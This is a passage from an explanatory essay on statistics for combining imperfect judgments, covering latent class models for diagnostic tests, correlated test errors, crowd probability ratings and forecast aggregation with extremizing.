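There are six unknowns. Each test has a false-negative rate m, the share of ill people it misses, and a false-positive rate f, the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Each population g has its own prevalence p_g, the share of people who are ill. As with Ana and Ben, the two tests' results supply three independent numbers in each population, which gives three equations. One of them is

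share positive on both tests = p_g × (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) + (1 − p_g) × f₁ × f₂

The multiplication again requires conditional independence. The design also requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations. The second population then adds three equations but only one unknown, its prevalence, for a total of six equations and six unknowns. If the error rates could differ between populations, there would be ten unknowns. The two prevalences must also differ, because otherwise the second population would only enlarge the sample from the first.

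Hui and Walter applied the method to two tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. In a school district in the southern United States, 14 of 555 people were positive on both tests, 4 on Mantoux only and 9 on Tine only. In a Missouri sanatorium, 887 of 1,322 people were positive on both, 31 on Mantoux only and 37 on Tine only. From these counts, they estimated that the prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. They also estimated that Mantoux misses 3.4% of cases and wrongly flags 0.7% of healthy people, while Tine misses 3.1% and wrongly flags 1.6%.

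In a second solution that fits the data equally well, 97.3% of people in the school district and 28.3% of those in the sanatorium have tuberculosis, and both tests are nearly always wrong. Hui and Walter exclude it by assuming that the established test is better than chance, meaning that its two error rates add up to less than 1. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* (2026) describes how the method still needs a prior belief about whether the tests are any good.

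Hui and Walter could check some of their estimates because the sanatorium researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis they had proven by growing the bacteria in culture. Mantoux missed 3.0% of these patients and Tine missed 3.3%, close to the estimates. Hui and Walter had no similar check for their estimates of the false-positive rates.

Both assumptions are doubtful in this example. Hui and Walter write that independence should be reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests that detect the same reaction on the arm. Error rates can also differ between populations. Walter and Irwig describe work on schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm disease, that assumed infections are heavier where the disease is common, so a test misses fewer of them there. People in a sanatorium may likewise have more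 obvious disease than people in a school district. Solving for the six unknowns uses all six equations, so none is left to test either assumption. A third population would help, because there would then be nine equations and seven unknowns.

### Tests that err together

If two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the estimates for every test can be wrong. Suppose half of all patients are ill and three tests are each right 80% of the time, which is a reliability of 0.6. If their errors are independent, each pair has a correlation of 0.36. Now suppose the first two share some errors, which raises the correlation between them to 0.48 and leaves the other two correlations unchanged. The agreement formula for three witnesses then overestimates the reliability of each of those two tests as √(0.48 × 0.36 / 0.36) = 0.69, or an accuracy of 85%. It underestimates the reliability of the third as √(0.36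 × 0.36 / 0.48) = 0.52, or an accuracy of 76%.

Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the size of this distortion in simulations, in a master's project that Walter supervised. In one set, three observers examine 2,000 people, of whom 5% are ill. Each observer misses 10% of the ill and wrongly flags 25% of the healthy. Torrance then made the first two observers' false positives increasingly dependent and fitted the usual model, which assumes independence. The averages were:

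| | True value | No dependence | Half of maximum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 6% | 11% | 17% |
| False negatives, dependent pair | 10% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| False negatives, third observer | 10% | 12% | 41% | 47% |
| False positives, dependent pair | 25% | 25% | 19% | 13% |
| False positives, third observer | 25% | 25% | 24% | 23% |

The maximum dependence in this set is not extreme. Both observers in the pair flag about 16% of healthy people, instead of the 6% expected if they were independent. But there are 1,900 healthy people and only 100 ill ones, so this amounts to about 300 healthy people. In the model, only the true state can account for agreement, so it classifies most of these 300 people as ill. The third observer correctly calls about 60% of them healthy, and the model counts those correct answers as missed cases.

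The distortion is smaller when the disease is common. With the same error rates and dependence but 40% of people ill, the estimated false-negative rate was 3% for the pair and 19% for the third observer, and the estimated prevalence was 42%. In the published version of this work, Torrance‐Rynard and Walter (1997) report that the bias is often relatively small but can be serious when prevalence is low and tests produce many false positives, as is typical when screening a whole population.

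In real data, it can be hard to tell whether an observer is inaccurate or just makes errors independently of the others. Walter and Irwig analysed chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had looked for pleural thickening, a scarring of the lining of the lungs. Using the model, Walter and Irwig estimated that the first and third readers missed 24% and 25% of cases, and the second missed 36%. The second also had more than three times the false-positive rate of the others. They accept that the second reader may be less accurate or may apply different criteria, but note that the results are also consistent with correlated errors between the first and third.

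The two-population design has the same weakness. Walter and Irwig report a 1985 analysis by Vacek, which found that positively correlated errors generally make both tests look more accurate than they are and can make the estimated prevalence too high or too low.

### Modelling the dependence

One remedy is to include the dependence in the model and estimate it too. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* (Dendukuri and Joseph, 2001) compares two ways of doing this, using data on 162 Cambodian refugees to Canada who were tested for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. A stool examination found it in 40 people (25%), and serology, a blood test, was positive for 125 (77%). Both tests were positive for 38.

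These results fit very different explanations. If the stool examination is perfect, 25% of the refugees are infected and serology wrongly flags 71% of the rest. If serology is perfect, 77% are infected and the stool examination misses 70% of them. Dendukuri and Joseph also mention the possibility that everyone is infected. This would require the tests to be dependent, because independent tests would both be positive for only about 31 people.

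Their first model, the fixed-effects model, adds a covariance for infected people and another for uninfected people. If the tests detect an infection with probabilities S₁ and S₂, then for an infected person

probability that both are positive = S₁ × S₂ + covariance

The model subtracts the same covariance from the probability that only the first test is positive and from the probability that only the second is positive, so each test's overall detection rate does not change.

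Their second model, the random-effects model, explains the dependence by giving each person a hidden "intensity" I, such as the number of parasites they carry. I is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Test j is positive for an infected person with probability Φ(aⱼ + bⱼI), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Both tests are therefore more likely to detect a heavy infection than a light one. If b is zero for both tests, their results are independent for infected people. Each test has separate values of a and b for uninfected people.

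Either approach adds unknowns. For two tests, the fixed-effects model has seven (the prevalence, four error rates and two covariances), but the results from one population supply only three independent numbers. According to Dendukuri and Joseph, an analyst who relies on the data alone needs at least four tests. Even four are not enough to estimate every possible dependence. They supply 15 independent numbers, and nine are needed to estimate the prevalence and the eight error rates. The remaining six are too few to estimate all 12 possible covariances, two for each of the six pairs of tests, so the analyst has to decide in advance which pairs might be dependent.

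With fewer tests, the missing information must come from another source. Dendukuri and Joseph used ranges that specialists in tropical disease considered plausible, such as 7% to 47% for the share of infections that the stool examination detects. An earlier analysis that assumed independence estimated the prevalence at 76% (95% interval 52% to 91%). The fixed-effects model gave 85% (54% to 99%), and the random-effects model gave 82%. When Dendukuri and Joseph set the covariances to their largest possible values, the two models gave 91% and 95%.

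Testing more refugees would not show which figure is right. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of the share of refugees with each of the four combinations of results, but many sets of error rates and covariances would still produce those shares, and the specialists' opinions are the only basis for choosing between them. Dendukuri and Joseph write that "any extrapolation to the truth involves a leap of faith".

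### Why a good fit does not prove independence

With three tests in one population, or two tests in two populations, the independence model has as many unknowns as numbers to fit, so it can fit the data perfectly even when the tests are dependent. This happens with Fay and Gus if Gus is copying.

With four tests, six numbers are left over, and an analyst can use them to check whether the model predicts all the combinations of results. Walter and Irwig warn that this check may have low power, meaning that it may often miss real dependence, and that a poor fit can have other causes, such as observers who improve over time. Torrance, however, found fairly good power in simulations with 4,000 people, and less bias with an independent fourth observer. But the dependence, measured by covariance, was at most half as strong in the four-observer simulations as in the three-observer ones, so weaker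 dependence may explain some of the reduction in bias. Torrance acknowledges that comparisons at equal strength might give different results.

A check can also look at the wrong feature of the data. To illustrate their software, Pullin and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets from the fitted anaesthetist model and found that the share of "2" ratings was consistent with the real share. However, this share does not depend on which anaesthetists gave a "2" to the same patient, so it reveals little about whether their errors are related. Pullin and colleagues say a proper assessment would need more such comparisons.

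### Current use

Medical researchers still use these models widely, and many still assume independence. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* (2025) evaluates three typhoid tests in an informal settlement in Nairobi, and defends the assumption by arguing that the tests have different targets. One detects *Salmonella* antigens, which are molecules from the bacterium, and the other two detect antibodies, which are the body's response to it. This defence is weaker for the two antibody tests because antibodies can remain after an infection has cleared, so a recovered patient may test positive on both.

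The concern is greater for tests with the same target. *Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests* (2026) uses a latent class model to compare rapid tests for river blindness, all of which detect a response to one parasite antigen, Ov16. If something other than a current infection triggers this response, all of the tests could give false positives. Adding more Ov16 tests would not expose the error, because they would share it.

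Other researchers model the dependence. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* (2025) evaluates four algorithms that search hospital records for pneumonia. It starts with an independence model and then allows the algorithm that uses diagnostic codes to depend on two of the others. Shared errors are plausible here because a doctor's mistaken suspicion of pneumonia may show up in several parts of the record. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026) points out that covariances added to model dependence in this way must stay within limits that keep every probability between 0 and 1, and that simple formulas for these limits rarely exist for more than two tests.

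Tests can seem to disagree because they measure different things. Some tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea, detect the bacterium itself, others the gene that produces its toxin, and others the toxin. A healthy carrier can be positive on the first kind and negative on the last without either test being wrong. *Determination of the performance of a novel diagnostic test for Clostridioides difficile* (2025) therefore uses four hidden classes instead of two, and a random effect for any remaining dependence between tests.

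When a model sorts patients into only two classes, it can be unclear which condition the classes represent. *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis* (2026) uses an EM algorithm to combine a genital DNA test, a visual examination and a search for parasite eggs in urine. The urine test mainly detects eggs passed in urine, not genital disease, but the researchers include it because the same infection causes both. A woman with a urinary infection and no genital disease could therefore test positive without any laboratory error. The estimated accuracies describe how well the tests detect whatever condition best explains their agreement, which may not be exactly the disease doctors want to diagnose.

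## 376 people rate the probability of 1,200 claims

Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists recorded a class from 1 to 4 for each patient, but not how sure they were. In an experiment published in 2025, 376 people judged the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims and gave the probability that each was true, for a total of 451,200 ratings. The researchers knew which claims were true, so they could test a method of combining ratings by withholding the answers and then comparing its results with them.

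The researchers wrote 200 claims in each of six areas: history, geography, science, social sciences and politics, sports and leisure, and arts and entertainment. Half the claims in each area were true. They recruited US citizens through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and excluded anyone who failed very easy test claims such as "All fish can fly". Participants had 20 seconds per claim, which left little time to look anything up. Of the 504 people they paid, 376 completed all six sessions.

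The claims were hard. A randomly chosen rating was on the correct side of 50% only 61% of the time. A majority vote of ten people was correct about 70% of the time, and the best methods reached about 83% with 50 or more ratings per claim.

### What a probability adds to a vote

Suppose two people put a claim at 45% and a third puts it at 95%. Under a majority vote, the claim counts as false, even though the first two people are almost undecided and the third is nearly certain. If all three are well calibrated, started from 50% and have independent evidence, we can multiply their odds. This gives 9/11 × 9/11 × 19, or about 12.7 to 1, so the claim is 93% likely to be true.

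Averaging the log-odds instead of adding them treats the ratings as if they all rested on the same evidence, and here it gives 70%. The sum and the average always give probabilities on the same side of 50%, so choosing between them changes how far the probability is from 50% but not which answer is more likely.

In the experiment, averaging the ratings was more accurate than counting votes. With at least three ratings per claim, averaging their log-odds was more accurate still, and with ten it was right about 75% of the time. Probabilities help even with only two ratings, because a disagreement can be settled in favour of the more confident person. When two votes disagree, the tie has to be broken by a coin toss, so a two-person majority is no more accurate than one person.

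### The same evidence, different numbers

This only helps if confidence means roughly the same thing from one person to the next. The participants' Brier scores show how far they were from that. The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (0 or 1), averaged over questions, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and a single rating in the experiment also scored about 0.25. People knew something about the claims, but their overconfidence raised their scores about as much as their knowledge lowered them.

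The researchers describe a person's use of the scale with two parameters, a confidence c and a bias b:

log-odds that the claim is true = (log-odds of the rating) / c − b

A person with c above 1 gives ratings that are too extreme, and one with a positive b leans too far towards "true". Suppose Ida and Jon both see evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and neither is biased (b = 0). Ida is overconfident, with c = 2, so she doubles the log-odds. This squares the odds to 16 to 1, and she reports 94%. Jon is cautious, with c = ½, so he halves the log-odds. This reduces the odds to 2 to 1, and he reports 67%.

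On another claim, Ida's evidence favours "true" by 4 to 1 and Jon's separate evidence favours "false" by 9 to 1. Ida again reports 94%, while Jon reports 25%. Their average rating is 60%, so the claim looks true. If we undo their distortions before combining their evidence, the odds that the claim is true are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, so it is probably false.

The parameter c also acts as a weight. If someone's ratings are unrelated to the truth, the best-fitting c is very large, and dividing by it moves all their ratings close to 50%. A large c can therefore mean either that a person exaggerates good evidence or that they have little evidence.

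The researchers estimated c and b from claims with known answers. Using one pair of values for all participants made little difference to accuracy, because only the shared bias can move the average log-odds across 50%, and dividing everyone's log-odds by the same number cannot. Using separate values for each person improved on the uncorrected log-odds average at every group size tested, from three to 100.

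### Learning each person's scale without an answer key

The researchers' unsupervised model does not take a rating of 94% at face value. It divides the scale into five equal bins and gives each person two histograms, which describe how often that person uses each bin for true claims and for false ones. Half the claims are true, so the prior odds are even, and Bayes' rule gives

odds that claim i is true = Πⱼ Pⱼ(bin | true) / Pⱼ(bin | false)

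where Πⱼ means multiplying over everyone who rated the claim, and "bin" is the one that person j's rating falls in. The model has no separate parameters for accuracy and miscalibration, but the histograms capture both. The difference between a person's two histograms reflects their accuracy, and the bins they favour reflect how they use the scale. If Ida puts 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones in the top bin, her 94% has a likelihood ratio of 4. If Jon does the same with the bin from 60% to 80%, his 67% has a ratio of 4 too.

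The researchers fitted the histograms with the EM algorithm that Dawid and Skene used for clinicians, which alternates between estimating everyone's histograms and estimating the probabilities of the claims. As with yes-or-no witnesses, three people are enough in principle if their errors are independent and each person's two histograms differ. To rule out the mirror-image solution, an observer has to assume that high ratings generally favour "true". Each person has eight unknowns instead of the two for a yes-or-no vote, so the method needs more data than it would with votes, including many ratings from the same people.

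An older model separates skill from use of the scale more explicitly. As *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) describes it, each question has a hidden probability π, and a person with calibration parameter δ perceives its log-odds as δ × log(π/(1−π)). The person's report scatters around this value, with less scatter the greater their expertise. But doubling every δ and halving every hidden log-odds would leave the perceived values unchanged. We can therefore infer from the reports that Ida is more extreme than Jon, but not which of them is well calibrated, unless we make a further assumption. In the histogram model, that assumption is independence, and the model's confidence is justified only to the extent that the assumption holds.

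### What known answers add

With 50 or more ratings per claim, the unsupervised model was right about 83% of the time, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the log-odds average with individually fitted c and b. A logistic regression trained on claims with known answers also reached about 83%. It predicts whether a claim is true from the average of its ratings and four measures of their spread and shape. So for people who had each rated hundreds of claims, using known answers did not clearly improve accuracy.

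An answer key is more useful when each person has rated only one claim, because the unsupervised model then has no other ratings from which to learn that person's histograms. The regression can still learn what the ratings of a true claim typically look like, regardless of who gives them. Trained on 100 claims with known answers and given 75 ratings per new claim, it was right about 83% of the time, significantly more often than methods that treat all raters alike. With 25 or fewer ratings per claim, it had no significant advantage.

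Known answers help mainly with calibration. The unsupervised model was overconfident because it counted overlapping evidence several times, while the log-odds averages were underconfident because they treated all the evidence as shared. The researchers corrected each method by fitting c and b to its combined probabilities on 100 claims with known answers, and the correction also worked on 950 other claims. With ten ratings per claim, it improved the Brier score of the individually corrected log-odds average from 0.20 to 0.16, but raised accuracy only from 76% to 77%.

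With ten ratings per claim, using a crowd instead of a single rating raised accuracy from 61% to about 70%, which was most of the total gain. Using probabilities on the log-odds scale added roughly five points, and correcting individuals added perhaps one more. It is unclear how much of that last point comes from weighting people and how much from correcting their use of the scale, since c does both. The final recalibration mainly made the probabilities more trustworthy.

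Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found the same two kinds of miscalibration in 39 sets of labels from human crowds. The share of votes for an answer usually understated the probability that it was correct, while the Dawid–Skene model was overconfident. They also prove that in a very large crowd of independent voters, the vote share can be calibrated only if the voters are, on average, almost always right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, for example, the winning answer gets about 60% of the votes but is nearly certain to be correct.

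Singer and colleagues tried to correct both the vote shares and the Dawid–Skene probabilities with temperature scaling, which for a yes-or-no question means fitting c and leaving b at zero. Scaling reduced the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 13.6 to 5.9 percentage points for Dawid–Skene, but only from 12.0 to 10.6 for vote shares. Averaging the vote shares with the Dawid–Skene probabilities before scaling reduced the gap from 10.6 to 8.5.

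A well-calibrated participant may not know much. Half the claims in the experiment were true, so a participant who answered 50% every time would have been perfectly calibrated. Calibrated forecasts can also contain more information together than their average suggests. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives an example in which one expert puts the daily chance of rain at 1/3 for the first two thirds of a period and at 2/3 for the rest, while another says 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards. If both are calibrated, it rains on 2/3 of days in the first third and on 2/3 in the last. The first expert's forecasts also require rain on 1/3 of days across the first two thirds. The rain in the first third already accounts for all of that, so it never rains in the middle third, even though both experts put the chance at 1/3.

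### When most people believe the same falsehood

If the participants' errors had been independent, the crowd would have been right much more than 83% of the time. A majority of 51 independent people who are each right 61% of the time is right about 95% of the time, and a majority of 187 is right 99.9% of the time. But accuracy stayed at around 83% when the researchers used more than 50 ratings. The combined ratings favored the wrong answer for about one claim in six, and adding more people of the same kind would not have helped.

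Suppose 35 of 50 people believe the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. If these people are right 61% of the time on other claims, each vote has a likelihood ratio of about 1.56, and the 20-vote margin gives odds of more than 7,000 to 1 in favor of the claim. Weighting people by their record doesn't fix this error, because people who are reliable on most subjects can share the mistake. Correcting their confidence doesn't fix it either, because they are sincerely reporting what they believe.

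Recalibration would make the error less extreme. If other claims with known answers show that the log-odds are four times too large, the probability falls from above 99.9% to about 90%. That may be accurate for claims with this much support, meaning that one in ten of them would be false. But we can't tell from the ratings that the claim about the Great Wall is one of the false ones.

In *How wise is the crowd*, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier argue that people whose answers converge tend to be more accurate and more competent, provided that their estimates are independent and unbiased. A shared misconception would bias their estimates. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) likewise treats agreement as a sign of a correct answer only where individuals do better than chance. Participants in the experiment did better than chance overall across the 1,200 claims, but not necessarily on each one.

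One partial remedy is to model how hard each question is. In *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) model each rating as depending on the question's difficulty as well as the forecaster's skill, so errors can be correlated because some questions are hard for everyone. With 85 forecasters and 180 questions, this model had a better Brier score than one that assumes independence. Lower confidence on hard questions reduces the penalty for a shared mistake, but it doesn't help the observer determine whether a claim is true.

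The histogram model can correct for a consistent liar by learning that their high ratings favour "false", but it cannot protect against someone who rates hundreds of claims honestly to earn a good record and then lies about the one that matters to them.

### From facts to forecasts

General-knowledge claims differ from forecasts in ways that favour these methods. Somebody in the crowd may know the capital of a country, but nobody knows who will win next year's election. The study also made exactly half the claims true and set the model's prior to 50% to match. If only 20% of a set of forecast events were going to happen, a 50% prior would make the estimated odds of each event four times too high. An observer could instead estimate the prior from the ratings, but this takes many questions.

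People may use the probability scale differently for different subjects. Murphy and Winkler found in 1984 that professional weather forecasters were very well calibrated. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found in 1981 that doctors gave probabilities of pneumonia as high as 88% when the actual figure was about 14%. Weather forecasters make many forecasts and soon learn the outcomes, which doctors often do not. A value of c fitted to a person's trivia ratings may therefore be wrong for their forecasts.

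To test whether incentives matter, the researchers in the 2025 experiment gave some participants imaginary coins under rules that rewarded different ratings. Under one rule, the reward fell in proportion to the gap between the rating and the truth, so a person who believed a claim was 70% likely did best by answering 100%. Under a rule based on the squared gap, the best answer was 70%, and under one based on the cubed gap, it was about 60%. The researchers found no significant effect on how well the combined ratings performed, but imaginary coins are a weak test of what forecasters do when money or reputation is at stake.

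Some evidence comes from tasks closer to forecasting. *Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* tested an unsupervised model on general-knowledge percentages and on football questions, such as the chance that a team leading 1–0 at half-time will win. The model outperformed the mean and the median on both. But the football answers were frequencies from a decade of matches, so participants were estimating how often something happens, which is easier to score than a forecast of one match. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) applied the same kind of two-parameter recalibration to forecasts by language models. In most of its 16 comparisons, the best recalibrated single model had a worse Brier score than the best combination of two.

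## Combining forecasters' probabilities in forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for events that have yet to happen, whereas the claims in the 2025 experiment were already true or false when people rated them. The organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran one of the best-known tournaments. From 2011 it posed about 100 to 150 questions a year on world affairs, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date.

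*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes the Good Judgment Project, the team that clearly won its forecasting tournament. The team recruited thousands of forecasters and each year promoted the best 1% to a group of "super-forecasters". Everyone who took part often enough received $150, regardless of accuracy, and a leaderboard showed the 20 best Brier scores. The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, but a forecaster who wants a place on the leaderboard may do better by exaggerating, because a few lucky extreme forecasts can beat many careful ones.

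Each of these events happens only once, and when a tournament starts nobody has a track record. For each event, the organiser has only a probability from each person.

### Two ways to average

The linear pool is the plain average of the n probabilities:

p = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds and converts the result back into a probability:

log(p/(1−p)) = [log(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + log(pₙ/(1−pₙ))] / n

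Both also have weighted versions, in which some forecasters count for more than others.

If one forecaster says 50% and another says 99%, the linear pool gives 74.5% and the logarithmic pool gives 91%. The results differ because 99% is very far from 50% on the log-odds scale. A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% is infinitely far from 50% on that scale and would determine the result alone, so Satopää and colleagues replaced such forecasts with 0.1% and 99.9%.

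Neither pool can produce a probability outside the range of the individual forecasts. This is a serious limitation if the forecasters have separate evidence, since their combined evidence may justify more confidence than any one of them has.

### What three forecasts of 70% imply

Suppose the forecasters share a prior with odds O₀, and their private signals are conditionally independent. Forecaster i multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio Lᵢ and reports the resulting odds, Oᵢ = O₀ × Lᵢ. An observer who knows the prior can therefore recover each likelihood ratio as Oᵢ/O₀. Multiplying the prior odds by all n of them gives O₁ × … × Oₙ / O₀ⁿ⁻¹, or in logarithms:

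combined log-odds = sum of the forecasters' log-odds − (n − 1) × prior log-odds

The subtraction is necessary because every forecast already includes the prior. Adding the log-odds of n forecasts counts the prior n times, when it should count once. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which the prior is 80% and two forecasters each report odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. Adding their log-odds gives 98.5%, but the correct answer is 94.1%.

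Now suppose three forecasters each say 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3. The product of their odds is about 12.7. What the observer should conclude depends on the prior:

| Shared prior | Prior odds | Combined odds | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12.7 / 1² = 12.7 | 93% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 12.7 / 2.33² = 2.33 | 70% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.7 / 4² = 0.79 | 44% |

Suppose three forecasters share a prior, see independent evidence, and each report a 70% probability. If the prior was 50%, they have three separate reasons to think the event more likely. If it was 70%, none of them has learned anything useful. If it was 80%, each has found a reason for doubt, and the three reasons together bring the probability below 50%, even though every forecast is 70%. The reports are identical in all three cases, so no rule that uses only the reports can be right in all of them.

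The table also assumes that the forecasters have separate evidence. If they all relied on the same evidence, the combined probability would be 70% whatever the prior, as with the two people who each gave a 70% chance that the van ran the light.

A probability may also not show how much evidence a forecaster has. In *Elicitation for Aggregation*, Frongillo, Chen and Kash (2014) imagine one person who puts the chance of rain at 80% after a day of studying radar images and another who says 10% after a glance outside. They suggest also asking forecasters how likely two independent samples are to match. Suppose two people each put the chance of rain in a town at 50%. The first has long records showing that it rains on half of all days, and the second knows nothing about the town and considers every rate of rain equally plausible. The first should say that two separate days have a 50% chance of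 matching, and the second should say 67%, because two days are more likely to match if the rate is very high or very low. This question works for rainy days but not for one-time events, such as whether France withdraws its troops from Mali by a given date.

### Two weak signs of a rare event

The prior matters most when the event is rare, and people's intuitions are then badly wrong. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. Of the newborns who test positive on test A, 70% have the trait, and of those who test positive on test B, 20% do. The tests are conditionally independent. If a newborn tests positive on both, the formula gives odds of

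(7/3 × 1/4) / (1/99) = 57.75

which is a probability of 98.3%. Test B looks weak because 80% of the newborns it flags are healthy. But a positive result on test B raises the probability from 1% to 20%, which multiplies the odds by about 25.

Piccione and Rubinstein put similar questions to students at New York University and the University of East Anglia, describing the trait's frequency only as "a very small proportion". They counted any answer of at least 91% as correct. Of 93 students, 3% were correct. Another 20% averaged the two figures to get 45%, 14% chose the higher figure, and 14% multiplied them to get an answer of 14%, which is lower than either test alone would suggest. When the figures were 80% and 60%, 1% of 91 students were correct. The students had no financial incentive to answer well, and Piccione and Rubinstein do not claim that these proportions apply to people in general.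 But they report that the correct answer also surprised many colleagues who know probability theory.

Tournament questions are often about events that probably won't happen. In one set of 123 questions that Satopää and colleagues analysed, 23 of the events (19%) occurred. If 19% is the right prior for an event and two forecasters with separate evidence each say 50%, the combined probability is 81%, whereas the linear and logarithmic pools both give 50%.

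### Why averages are often too cautious

Tournament researchers often move the average forecast closer to 0 or 1, which they call extremizing. A common method is to multiply the logarithmic pool's log-odds by a constant. With a constant of 2, for example, 70% becomes 84%.

One justification is that each forecaster lacks information that others have. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, attribute this argument to a 2014 paper by Jonathan Baron and colleagues. A sensible forecaster allows for what they don't know by giving a probability closer to 50%. The group has more information than any one member, but the average of its forecasts is still as close to 50% as its members' forecasts typically are.

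The linear pool has a further bias towards the middle, because probabilities can't go above 100%. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster's odds are four times too high and another's are four times too low, so they report 98.7% and 82.6%. The linear pool gives 91%. The logarithmic pool gives 95%, because the two errors are equal and opposite on the log-odds scale and cancel.

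Satopää and colleagues built a model to work out how far an average should move. They treat all the information about an event as a pool of tiny particles, some positive and some negative, and the event happens if their total is above zero. A forecaster sees the sum X of a share δ of the particles and reports the probability that the total is positive, which is Φ(X/√(1−δ)), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. A forecaster with no information always says 50%, and one who sees nearly all the particles is nearly certain and nearly always right.

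Suppose that all n forecasters see the same share δ, and that any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common. The effective number of forecasters, meaning how many with no overlap would know as much as this group, is

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

The best combination converts each forecast to the scale Φ⁻¹(p), which resembles log-odds, and takes the average. It then multiplies this average by

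m × √((1 − δ) / (1 − mδ))

and converts back. For three forecasters who each see 20% of the particles and say 70%, the result is 70% if they all see the same ones, because m is 1. If half of each forecaster's information overlaps with each colleague's, m is 1.5 and the result is 80%. If nothing overlaps, m is 3 and the result is 99%. With an overlap of one half, m never exceeds 2, however many forecasters join.

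The 99% is higher than the 93% that the Bayesian formula gives for a 50% prior, because the formula assumes conditional independence, which is not the same as having no overlap. In this model, the sum of the forecasters' separate pieces of information decides the event. If the event happened and one piece was negative, the others are more likely to have been positive. The signals are therefore negatively correlated given the truth, which makes agreement between forecasters stronger evidence than it would be under conditional independence.

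The observer rarely knows δ or λ, but Satopää and colleagues estimate them from the forecasts on a single event. They take forecasts far from 50% as a sign that people are well informed, and similar forecasts as a sign that their information overlaps. The second inference is risky, because people with separate evidence can also agree. If three people all forecast 70%, the method would estimate complete overlap and leave the answer at 70%.

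Satopää and colleagues tried the method on forecasts by 44 super-forecasters for the 123 events, with about 24 forecasts per event. The Brier score was 0.132 for the linear pool, 0.128 for the logarithmic pool and 0.123 for the model. Forecasting 19% for every event, the share that occurred, would have scored 0.152, although nobody knew that share in advance. The gain is modest, and they present the comparison as a simple demonstration, not a thorough test. Their model also assumes a prior of 50%, which is far from 19%.

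### Where extremizing hurts

Extremizing works badly for people who already share their information. Satopää and colleagues note that the average forecast of a team of super-forecasters often needs little or no adjustment. Super-forecasters each know a lot and discuss the questions with each other, so their average forecast already reflects most of the team's information.

Extremizing also does harm when the crowd is wrong. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) compared methods on 14 sets of yes-or-no questions. Four sets came from the Good Judgment Project, three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA contest, and seven from MIT researchers, who asked about topics such as state capitals, art prices and skin lesions. In the table, the extremized pool is the logarithmic pool with its log-odds doubled, and the Brier scores are averaged over the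 sets in each group.

| Source | How often the majority was right | Linear pool | Extremized pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4 sets) | 90–96% | 0.081 | 0.041 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3 sets) | 86–92% | 0.090 | 0.072 |
| MIT (7 sets) | 58–76% | 0.205 | 0.263 |

The extremized pool was better on all seven tournament sets and worse on all seven MIT sets. On the MIT questions, its average score was worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. When most people share a misconception, as in the Great Wall of China example, extremizing makes the combined forecast more confident in it. The tournament scores are low partly because Wang and colleagues used each person's last forecast on a question, though they found a similar pattern with first forecasts.

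Extremizing can move a forecast in the wrong direction. If the prior is 80% and three independent forecasters each say 70%, the right answer is 44%, but doubling the log-odds gives 84%. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore move the average away from the prior instead of away from 50%. If we make the gap between the average and the prior 1.5 times as large, for example, three forecasts of 70% become 80% when the prior is 50%, and 65% when it is 80%.

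They prove that this helps when, roughly, each further forecaster adds less information than the last. Someone with all the forecasters' evidence could improve on the prior by some amount, and they measure each method by the share of that improvement it guarantees. With two forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 71%, and extremizing away from the prior guarantees 76%. With five forecasters, the figures are 20%, 34% and 41%. The guarantees fall because a larger group has more evidence, some of which might go unused. Any fixed multiplier is a compromise, because forecasts based on identical evidence need no extremizing and those based on independent evidence need a lot.

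### Rules for an observer who doesn't know the prior

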